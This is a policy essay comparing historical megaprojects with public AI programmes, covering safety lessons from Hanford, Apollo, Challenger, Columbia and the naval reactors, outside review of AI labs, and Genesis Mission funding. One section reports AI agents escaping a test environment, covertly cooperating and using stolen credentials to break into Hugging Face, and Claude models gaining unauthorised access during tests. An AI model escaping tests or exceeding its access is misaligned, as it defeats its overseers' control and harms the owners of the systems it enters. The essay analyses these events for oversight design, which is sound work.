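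**The basic science was already in hand.** Germany shows that the science is not enough on its own either. Wellerstein (2013) explains in *The price of the Manhattan Project* that German scientists had discovered fission and were not too far behind the Allies in understanding it, but their government never built the industry to make the materials for a bomb. Programmes that succeeded without the science are much harder to find. The nearest case is implosion, which the bomb designers had to make work in about a year. But they already knew what the explosives had to do, and they could have used the uranium bomb if they failed.

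Japan's trade ministry modelled the organisation of the Fifth Generation project on the VLSI project, and both borrowed engineers from rival companies. Sakakibara notes that by the mid-1970s chip researchers had many ideas ready to test. The Fifth Generation's planners had no comparable set of ideas for making a computer understand language. But this was not the only difference, since the chip makers also knew they could sell the result. People also tend to decide that the science was ready only after a project has worked, which also weakens the argument about "ripe" technologies.

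A programme does not seem to need a single customer to succeed. The genome project served thousands of laboratories, the VLSI project served five competitors, and the exascale software had to satisfy ten Energy Department offices, yet all three succeeded. The National Security Agency was the only customer for the giant supercomputer it planned in the 1980s, and it gave up before building one. Having one customer probably did save time for the Army and NASA projects, because each agency knew what it wanted and could settle arguments. A project with many users does need someone who can choose between them, as Tarui did when he picked the researchers.

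The genome project had stable funding, with a US budget that rose every year from $28 million in 1988 to $437 million in 2003. The Manhattan Project's funding was not stable, going from a first grant of $6,000 in 1940 to $100 million a month in mid-1944. There and in Apollo, it mattered more that the money arrived when the engineers needed it. The Fifth Generation and the Human Brain Project both kept their funding for about ten years and still missed their main goals.

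Of the four conditions, the state of the science seems to matter most, but five programmes are too few to prove it. They succeeded in different fields and decades, one of them during a world war, and a different choice of cases might point to another condition. Steady funding may also be partly a result of success, because a project whose science is ready makes visible progress, which makes politicians more willing to keep paying for it. The conditions are more useful as questions to ask about a proposal than as a way to predict its outcome.

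### Three goals for a public AI programme

Governments could set many goals for AI. The table applies the conditions to three of them.

| Goal | Measurable end point | Basic science in hand | One customer | Stable money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A larger public computer | Yes | Yes | No, but it doesn't need one | Feasible, since construction takes a few years |
| A model that matches the best private one | Only if the sponsor fixes a date | Mostly, though companies keep details secret | Possibly a government | Difficult, because the cost rises as the target moves |
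| A reliable way to make advanced AI safe | No | No | No | Possible, but nobody knows for how long |

The computer most resembles the programmes that succeeded. Engineers know how to connect large numbers of chips, and anyone can check whether the machine runs at the promised speed. Building the EU's planned gigafactories is a goal of this kind. The main risk, which Kothe describes, is that the builders deliver what they promised after the users' needs have changed. A government could reduce this risk by leaving part of the budget uncommitted.

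Matching the best private model is harder, mainly because companies keep releasing better ones. A public laboratory that takes two years to match today's best model will then be two years behind. To catch up, it has to improve faster than the companies do or find a cheaper method. The VLSI project shows that a public effort can catch up with a leader that is still improving, but its researchers came from companies that were already close behind and would make the product themselves. A government could instead promise to match the best model of a particular date. That fixed target might be enough for public services or research, but meeting it would not put the country level with the leading companies.

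The safety goal is different in kind because no single test can show that it has been met. "Safe" here means that an AI system avoids serious harm and does what the people responsible for it intend, even in situations nobody has tested. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At a million tasks a day, that would be about 3,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way when tested, and neither assumption is secure for a system more capable than the people checking it.

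The underlying science is missing too. In 1941 physicists could use measurements of uranium to estimate roughly how much of it a bomb would need, but nobody can calculate from the numbers inside a large AI model how it will behave in a new situation. Researchers have several partial methods, such as studying a model's internal workings or using one model to check another, but no accepted theory predicts which of them will keep working as models improve. A planner therefore can't list the remaining steps, estimate their cost or be sure that a general solution exists. DARPA's vision researchers were in a similar position in 1985, and so were the neuroscientists who hoped to explain thought by simulating a brain.

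Trying several methods at once, as Groves did, would help less here than it did with the bomb. If four independent methods each have a 50 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 94 percent. If each has a 5 percent chance, it is only 19 percent, and a programme would need 54 methods to reach 94 percent. Methods that share a mistaken assumption would also tend to fail together, which makes the real odds worse.

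This is a reason to organise safety research differently, not to spend less on it. With so many uncertain methods to try, a distributed programme suits the problem better than a single laboratory with a deadline. Its managers could still set measurable targets for parts of the work, such as finding a fault planted in a test model without the researchers' knowledge. If one method kept passing such tests on more capable models, the government would have a reason to concentrate its money on that method.

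## What urgency and secrecy do to safety

The computing and brain programmes put very few people in danger. When one failed, the losses were money and scientists' time. The best evidence on how haste and secrecy affect safety therefore comes from nuclear and space programmes, in which mistakes killed people and governments held inquiries. Applying that evidence to AI is an inference, because engineers understood reactors and rockets much better than anyone now understands a large AI model.

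### The 1984 warning about military AI

The closest direct example is a dispute over Strategic Computing. In 1984 Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman wrote *Strategic Computing: An Assessment* for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group of computer scientists concerned about military uses of their work. Ornstein had helped to build the ARPANET's first switching computers, so DARPA could not easily dismiss him as uninformed.

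DARPA had presented AI as a remedy for ordinary military software, which was too rigid to cope with an enemy's surprises. The three critics replied that an AI system is still a computer system and may act wrongly in any situation its designers did not foresee. Testers can test only the situations they think of, and nobody can stage a realistic nuclear war. The critics therefore opposed using AI for decisions in which an error could be devastating.

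Smith later gave the example of an American radar in Greenland that reported a massive Soviet missile attack in October 1960, when it had detected the rising moon. The radar worked properly, but its designers had forgotten about the moon. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York that day.

DARPA said its systems would help commanders, not replace them, and this was true of the pilot's assistant and the naval system. But its 1983 plan also said that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely in missile defence. When senators asked in April 1984 what would happen if a president made a mistake in a missile-defence crisis, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, suggested that technology might prevent the mistake. The agency kept all three planned applications.

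The critics' prediction was never tested, because the AI did not work well enough for anyone to trust it with such decisions. But DARPA had published its plan, so the critics could make their case in public, which outsiders could not have done with a secret programme. By the following spring, the magazine Science for the People had also run an article on the programme in its *Computing the Future* (1985) issue.

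### Three ways a programme can become less safe

A deadline raises the cost of stopping work to fix a fault. Suppose engineers find a fault with a 1 in 50 chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. Ignoring it costs $100 million on average, so it is worth spending $20 million on a month's delay to fix it. But if the delay would miss a public deadline, and the programme's leaders would pay $150 million to avoid that, they will carry on even though the risk is the same.

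Secrecy excludes people who might dispute the 1 in 50. It can also keep insiders from learning about a hazard. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's uranium site, did not know what the enriched uranium they produced was for and were storing it in dangerous quantities. Enough of it in one place can start a chain reaction. After a visiting scientist noticed the problem, the Army relaxed its secrecy and let Feynman tell the plant's engineers how a chain reaction works, so that they could redesign the storage.

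The third problem arises when one body both promotes the work and checks it. The US Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear power and regulated it until 1974, when Congress transferred regulation to a separate agency.

The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | Pressure to hurry | Secrecy | Who checked safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1945–46 | The war, which had just ended | High | The laboratory |
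| Hanford, from 1944 | The war, then the arms race | High | The Army and its contractor, later the Atomic Energy Commission |
| Apollo 1, 1967 | A Moon landing before 1970 | Low | NASA |
| Challenger, 1986 | A plan for 24 flights a year | Low | NASA |
| Columbia, 2003 | A space station part due in February 2004 | Low | NASA |
| US naval reactors, from the late 1940s | The Cold War | High | The office that built them, with some outside review |

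In every case in the table, including the one success, the organisation doing the work did most of the checking, so self-checking alone cannot explain the accidents. The shuttle accidents also show that a programme can fail badly even in public view.

### Los Alamos and Hanford

On the night of 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium at Los Alamos to see how close it came to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto it, and the burst of radiation killed him 25 days later. The laboratory then required at least two people and two radiation monitors for such experiments.

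Nine months later, Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment with the same plutonium. He had removed the spacers meant to stop the two halves of a metal shell from closing, and was holding them apart with a screwdriver. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand and moved them to remotely controlled equipment in another building.

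Both accidents happened after Japan had announced its surrender, so the wartime deadline cannot have directly caused them. Scientists had become used to taking such risks during the war and kept taking them. Daghlian's death led to new rules, but these did not change the scientists' habits. The remote equipment made it impossible for a slip of the hand to kill anyone nearby.

The effect of haste is easier to measure at Hanford, in Washington State, which made plutonium for the bomb. Fuel from its reactors contained radioactive iodine, which loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Waiting 32 days before dissolving the fuel leaves a sixteenth of the iodine, and waiting 90 days leaves less than a two-thousandth. The Army wanted plutonium quickly, so the plant processed fuel early and released the iodine through its chimneys. It released about 700,000 curies in the 1940s, mostly in 1945,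 compared with fewer than 20 in the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island.

Secrecy let this kind of risk continue in peacetime. In December 1949 operators deliberately processed fuel that had cooled for only about 16 days, which released about 8,000 more curies of iodine. They did this to help the military learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants. Families downwind drank local milk without knowing about the iodine. The government revealed the releases only in 1986, after residents and journalists demanded the records.

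The harm to health is uncertain. A large government-funded study found in 2002 that people who had received higher doses as children did not have more thyroid disease. The damage to the land is clearer. Tanks of liquid waste leaked about a million gallons into the soil, and the clean-up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Wartime managers had treated the tanks as a temporary measure that their successors could replace.

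### Apollo 1

Three astronauts died on 27 January 1967 when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, in which many ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards and took at least 90 seconds to remove. The rocket contained no fuel, so NASA had not classed the test as hazardous.

NASA had used pure oxygen in all its earlier crewed flights without a fire. Its review board consisted mostly of NASA staff, but it still found that the organisations responsible had failed to recognise the danger, and it criticised the wiring and workmanship. Congress then learned that Apollo's programme director had sent the capsule's manufacturer a severe criticism of its work in December 1965. NASA had not passed this criticism on to the committees that funded the agency.

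Apollo's recovery is good evidence that an urgent programme can correct itself. Engineers replaced flammable materials, mixed nitrogen into the cabin's air on the launch pad and designed a hatch that opened outwards in seconds. NASA did not fly another crew for 21 months, but still reached the Moon before 1970.

Several circumstances helped the programme recover. The accident was public, so nobody could pretend that the design was sound. Congress was already funding a large programme and kept funding it. The schedule had some slack, and engineers working on the rocket and the lunar lander could use the 21 months. Fire is also a familiar hazard with known remedies. Such a recovery would be much harder in a programme whose accidents were secret or whose engineers did not know the cause.

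### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the rubber seals had stiffened in the cold.

The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised NASA not to launch below 12°C. The forecast was close to freezing. One NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for time to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. According to the presidential commission that investigated, NASA's staff had in effect asked the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.

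The engineers had good evidence but did not present it well. Three of the 20 earlier flights with seals at about 19°C or warmer had damage, compared with all four of the colder flights. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts and left out the flights without damage, which hid the pattern.

The commission blamed pressure to launch more often and a flawed process for making decisions. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nine years on the records and offered a different explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the managers had not knowingly broken safety rules. Over several years they had come to regard a fault as normal, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". It worked roughly like this:

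1. The design assumed that hot gas would never damage the seals, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.
2. They studied it, calculated that the seals could survive more damage than they had seen, and accepted the risk.
3. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation.
4. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted, not with the original design.

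Each decision looked reasonable to the people who made it. But a run of successful flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If every flight had a 4 percent chance of disaster, NASA would still have had a 38 percent chance of safely completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. Feynman, who served on the commission, found that managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while some engineers put it near 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

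If, as Vaughan argues, most managers sincerely believed the shuttle was safe, someone outside the group has to compare its current safety standard with the original one. Stricter enforcement might have helped if managers had simply been breaking rules under pressure. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which a large organisation loses important information as reports pass between departments and get shorter, even when nothing is officially secret.

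### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return 16 days later, and its seven astronauts died. Foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which NASA had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. While the crew was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get images of the damage, but managers declined to ask for them.

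The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* contrasts these events with the culture NASA first described to investigators, in which any employee could stop work at the slightest sign of a problem. The Board found that this description "did not reflect reality". Shuttle safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence, even when they had the tools for a better assessment. Much of their funding came from the shuttle programme they were supposed to check.

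The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found few differences between the organisational causes of the Challenger and Columbia accidents. NASA had created a new safety office after Challenger, but people in charge of the schedule could still outweigh it. The Board proposed a technical authority with no responsibility for cost or schedule, and warned that NASA's staff would resist the changes.

One objection is that "culture" can explain any accident after the event. In *NASA Cultures*, part of a NASA history volume, the political scientist Todd La Porte calls culture a "slippery concept". If it can't be measured beforehand, nobody can tell whether a reform has improved it. It is easier to check who pays the safety staff and who can overrule them.

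### The naval reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence against the idea that urgency and secrecy make accidents likely. Captain Hyman Rickover began it in the late 1940s, and the first nuclear submarine, Nautilus, put to sea in January 1955, less than three years after construction began. The Navy kept its reactor designs secret, yet by 2003 it had run its reactors for more than 5,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident.

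No accidents in 5,000 reactor-years is a strong record, but it is consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate as high as 0.06 percent per reactor per year. With about 100 reactors in use, that would be one accident every 17 years on average.

The reactors also have a better record than the early submarines. USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 men, probably after a pipe burst and the reactor shut down, leaving the crew without enough power to surface. The Navy then created SUBSAFE, a system for certifying the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface. According to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*, the Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine to a safety or maintenance problem, and every employee attends an annual session about Thresher.

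NASA studied the Navy's methods shortly before and after the loss of Columbia. NASA (2003) attributed the reactor programme's safety practice to features of its leadership, organisation and management. Four differences from NASA's shuttle programme seem most important:

- Rickover ran the office for more than 30 years, and his successors serve eight-year terms. A director who accepts a shortcut is likely still to be in charge when it causes trouble.
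- Bad news had several ways to reach the top. Submarine captains and inspectors at shipyards wrote directly to the director, and staff had to present minority opinions even when a meeting seemed to agree.
- Engineers built and ran a full-sized reactor on land before sending one to sea, then improved a small number of designs over many years.
- The programme needed public trust. A serious release of radiation would have closed foreign ports to nuclear ships.

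Rickover's office both promoted and checked reactors, and it was responsible for their cost and schedule. In that respect it doesn't support the Columbia Board's proposal. But civilian nuclear regulators' staff with security clearances also reviewed the designs, so outsiders could examine secret work without publishing it. In 1991 congressional auditors, who had often criticised the Energy Department's bomb factories, gave the naval reactor sites a favourable report.

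Other military reactor programmes did worse. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho, whose control rods had been sticking for months, exploded and killed three men when one of them lifted a rod too far. The Soviet Navy, also in a hurry and even more secretive, sent the submarine K-19 to sea without a backup cooling system. Eight of its crew died within weeks of a reactor leak in July 1961. The American naval programme shows that a secret and urgent programme can be safe, but it looks like an exception.

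Rickover's programme is also an awkward precedent for AI. His engineers could calculate how a reactor would respond to a fault, and they repeated proven designs. AI companies cannot make such calculations for their models, which they change every few months.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

A state programme might still be safer than private development, which is the alternative for now. The evidence from 2026 suggests that private companies have some of NASA's problems but are more open than Hanford was.

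In July, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the agents had been communicating and working together beforehand. Anthropic also found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests that its staff believed had no internet connection.

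Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of its models' activity and reported three incidents. While collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, its staff noticed that the scan had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider scan of roughly 481 million records, which found nothing else as serious. Outside review was therefore useful before the reviewers had read anything, because preparing for it made the company check its own work.

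Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company had told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. People at NASA had also attributed a warning sign to a minor technical cause.

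In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic harm from its models was unlikely (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this claim on several others, including that the models probably cannot do much harm undetected, that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably catch the dangerous cases.

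The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of their training or the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This safety argument weakens as models improve. It also resembles the argument that the shuttle was safe because past flights had succeeded, since the absence of a disaster so far is little evidence that the next, more powerful system will be safe.

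Anthropic could have vetoed that review or removed parts of it, but did neither. METR got much more access for its next study but could publish less of the evidence. It said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a list of the topics affected by the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that the risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

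Anthropic sets that threshold, judges whether its models have crossed it, and revised it after its previous risk report. A revision may be justified, as engineers often learn that their first limit was badly chosen. But NASA's engineers also had technical reasons each time they accepted more damage to the seals. An outsider with the power to approve or reject such changes would make it easier to tell justified revisions from ones like NASA's.

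A state could require fuller access by law and give inspectors security clearances, as the Navy did with its reactor designs. But it could also classify the findings, and the public would then not learn even the conclusions that METR was free to publish. Hiscott and colleagues reported that the White House has already declined to release its framework for evaluating the most capable models. Whether state control would improve these reviews therefore depends mostly on whether anyone outside the project could read them.

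### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported the dismissals on 2 October, a week before the company explained them publicly.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak said the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The researchers said in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from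 material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

Outsiders cannot decide who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. A company may have good reasons to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, even if they work on safety. But the effect on other staff does not depend on who is right. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that the three researchers feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement. An employee who can't tell what contact with an evaluator is allowed may avoid contact altogether.

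US government employees have legal protection when they report dangers, and an inspector general can investigate their reports. This protection is weaker in secret work. Someone who gives classified information to an outsider can go to prison, and an agency can end a career by withdrawing a security clearance. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals cannot review an agency's reasons for refusing a clearance.

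Secrecy can prevent people who resign on principle from explaining why. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, and had to promise not to tell his colleagues his reason. By contrast, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 over fears that AI could cause human extinction, he said so in a post that drew wide public attention, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A secret AI project would probably make it harder for staff to warn the public, unless its founders created a protected way to report concerns to someone outside it.

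### Outside assessors and the training delay

Since October, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic as its employees. The company compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they assess. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced in November that four organisations, including METR, would do similar work there. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

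Comparing METR to bank examiners overstates its power, because examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot send them away. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw, and is socially too close to the companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some company employees. This does not make its findings wrong, and several have been unwelcome to Anthropic. But METR can only report a danger and cannot order anyone to stop.

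A state has a clear potential advantage in safety because it can create inspectors with legal powers. It can do this without owning the laboratory, and it may inspect a private company more strictly than a project on which its own prestige depends. The Atomic Energy Commission had legal powers, but at Hanford it was overseeing its own plant.

On 30 November Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A company can therefore choose to slow down without an accident or an order, which NASA's managers did not do before either shuttle was lost. But smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. ABC News'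 *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had reported in November that the company was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier.

A government could order all the laboratories in its country to pause together, but it would still face the pressure of a race with other countries. Apollo's 21-month interruption followed three public deaths. Little in the record suggests that a state programme would wait that long over a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

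### Design choices

The record best supports a separate regulator with the power to stop work. It needs its own budget and technical staff, and should not be responsible for the schedule. After the Apollo fire, Congress created a safety panel for NASA that could only advise, and it did not prevent either shuttle accident. A builder can sometimes check itself well, as the naval programme did, but that took an unusual organisation and a director, Rickover, who stayed for decades. A government designing an AI programme cannot count on reproducing those conditions.

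Good evidence also supports protected reporting, but it isn't enough. Thiokol's and Columbia's engineers did speak up, but they needed someone outside the chain of command who had to respond before the work continued. In a secret programme, this person would need a security clearance and the right to go directly to the legislature. The naval practice of asking for minority opinions takes little effort and would be worth copying, although the evidence for it comes mainly from one organisation.

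Safety limits should be written down in advance, and the people who want to continue should not be able to change them on their own. This follows from Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident and the similar pattern before Columbia. But both accidents happened at NASA, and a safety limit for AI is harder to write than a limit on damage to a rubber seal.

Governments should keep secret how to build a dangerous system, but not the fact that it has failed. The US government could have told Hanford's neighbours that radioactive iodine was falling on their fields without revealing how to make plutonium. The evidence for publishing accidents is fairly strong, since the Apollo fire was public and led to quick repairs, while the secret releases at Hanford went on for years. In AI the two kinds of information are harder to separate, because an account of how one model escaped may also help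 another to escape.

The schedule should also include slack. Apollo had some, and met its deadline despite the fire. Apollo is only one case, but a few spare months are a small drawback compared with having leaders who think they can't stop the programme.

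## Whether the record applies when private companies lead

Governments paid for most of the earlier programmes because few companies wanted to. No firm would have built an atomic bomb or gone to the Moon at its own expense, and DARPA supplied most American funding for AI until the 1990s. Private companies now spend far more than any government on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time. The record may therefore be a poor guide to new programmes. But if officials come to depend on the companies they pay and supervise, the record's lessons about control may matter more than before.

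### The sums compared

Manhattan Project spending peaked in 1944 at about $940 million, or 0.42 percent of the US GDP of about $224 billion. Apollo spending peaked in 1966 at about $3 billion, or 0.37 percent of a GDP of $815 billion. US GDP is now about $32 trillion, so a project of the same relative size, about 0.4 percent of GDP, would cost roughly $128 billion a year.

Early in 2026, Amazon forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year. Alphabet, which owns Google, forecast $175–185 billion and Meta $115–135 billion, while Microsoft was spending at a rate of about $150 billion a year. The total for the four companies is about $655 billion, using the middle of each range.

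| Spending | Amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944 | $0.94 billion | 0.42% |
| Apollo, 1966 | About $3 billion | 0.37% |
| A project of similar relative size in 2026 | About $128 billion | 0.4% |
| Capital spending by four companies, 2026 forecasts | About $655 billion | 2% |
| Genesis Mission, federal commitments over several years | Over $5 billion | 0.016% |
| EU gigafactories, public money over several years | €10 billion | 0.036% |

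Some of the companies' money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some goes to sites outside the United States. But even two thirds of the total would be more than three times the cost of a new Manhattan Project. The European Future AI Initiative has little more than €1 billion, a negligible amount by comparison.

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated that an American project with government funding at the peak rate of these older programmes could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the computing used for OpenAI's leading model of 2023, GPT-4. Private spending has since overtaken that budget. A project the size of the Manhattan Project would now add only about a fifth to what the four companies spend.

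The estimate is still useful in one respect, because it assumed that the government would gather the chips for a single enormous training run. The companies compete with one another and use many of their chips to serve customers, so a government could still change what happens by pooling existing chips, as Aschenbrenner wants. To do so, it would need legal authority over the companies more than money.

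### When a public programme has private rivals

Some earlier government projects had private funders or competitors. Companies paid for more than half of Japan's VLSI chip project, which met its goal. The Human Genome Project gained a private competitor in May 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the human genome in three years for about $300 million, a tenth of the public budget. The public scientists brought their deadline forward, and the two sides announced draft sequences together in June 2000.

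Celera used the public project's free data but charged for access to its own. The economist Heidi Williams later found that scientists and companies did 20 to 30 percent less work on genes that Celera had held, even though it held them for two years at most. The public project was therefore valuable even with a faster private rival, because it kept the results open. But Celera was much smaller than the public programme, whereas AI companies are more than a hundred times larger than the public programmes in their field.

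Public and private work can also complement each other. Brookhaven, one of the Energy Department's national laboratories, began the collection of protein structures that became the Protein Data Bank. Google DeepMind used the data bank to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts protein shapes, and the company's researchers shared a Nobel Prize in 2024. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites this as an example of what the department does well.

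### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is an attempt to combine public and private resources in this way across much of American science. President Trump signed the order creating it on 24 November 2025. Its purpose is to use AI in research, not to build AGI, although his administration compared it to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs it and is building a platform to connect the department's supercomputers, data and laboratory equipment. The director is Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and a former head of IBM's research division.

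Genesis has the name and publicity of a megaproject but spends its money more like a distributed programme. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications, or about one in 18, as Stan reported. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest project will get $60 million over three years to help deliver nuclear plants faster and run them more cheaply.

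By October the Department of Energy counted 297 first-year projects. Its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) lists 12 new large awards, totalling $159 million, on subjects from fusion to enzyme design. If one of these teams fails, the others can carry on, which was not true of the layers in DARPA's pyramid.

### How much of the money is new

The 2025 order committed no funding, as the American Institute of Physics (AIP) pointed out. The figure of over $5 billion came in July from the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), which said more than 15 agencies would contribute.

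AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) gives some of the components. The Energy Department put in over $250 million. The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from its 2027 budget, and NASA's head estimated that his agency would add over $100 million in the next few years. Together these come to about $1.85 billion, most of which depends on a 2027 budget that Congress has not passed.

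Much of the $5 billion is redirected from existing research budgets. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the money would come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

The Energy Department's share is easier to trace. It awarded over $320 million for the platform in December 2025, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025), and later offered about $294 million for research projects. IFP found that most of this came from the department's regular budget. Congress had also provided $265 million for AI in the 2025 tax and spending law, which would cover only 43 percent of these awards even if all of it went to them.

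The administration then asked for $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing, partly to support three AI supercomputers. It planned to take the money from hydrogen projects that Congress had already funded (Zhang, 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. The Senate's draft budget would allow about $468 million for Genesis work (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Gil told Wilkinson that the programme was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale without Congress.

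The same budget request would cut the department's Office of Science by $1.1 billion. It would also cut the NSF's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, according to *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026). Together these cuts would take about $5.9 billion from research in one year, more than the announced federal commitments to Genesis over several years. Congress may well refuse, since it kept the NSF's budget about the same from 2025 to 2026.

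Some scientists believe the department is already taking money from other research to pay for Genesis. Cho reported fears that the Office of Science, with its $8.2 billion budget, could shrink, and physicists told *Science* they expected their programmes to lose money to Genesis. In an interview for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds.

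Genesis clearly draws on ordinary research budgets, but that doesn't prove any particular experiment lost its grant to pay for it, because the administration wanted to cut much of this research anyway. To show that, someone would have to compare each programme's spending before and after Genesis began, and find out what officials had planned for that programme without Genesis.

### What doubling productivity would mean

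Gil says the aim is to double the "productivity and impact" of American research and development within a decade, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). In its announcement, the White House instead promised to double its "output". These targets differ because productivity depends on spending as well as output. Suppose a country doubles its research output while raising its spending from $1,000 billion to $1,500 billion. Its output per dollar rises by only a third. If it instead cuts spending by a fifth and its output stays the same, its productivity rises by 25 percent.

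Results are also hard to count. The number of scientific papers is a poor measure, especially now that AI makes papers quicker to write. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) compared productivity growth in the whole economy with the number of researchers. By that measure, American research productivity had halved about every 13 years. If the trend continued, it would fall to 59 percent of its present level in ten years, so doubling it in that time would mean reaching about 3.4 times the level on trend.

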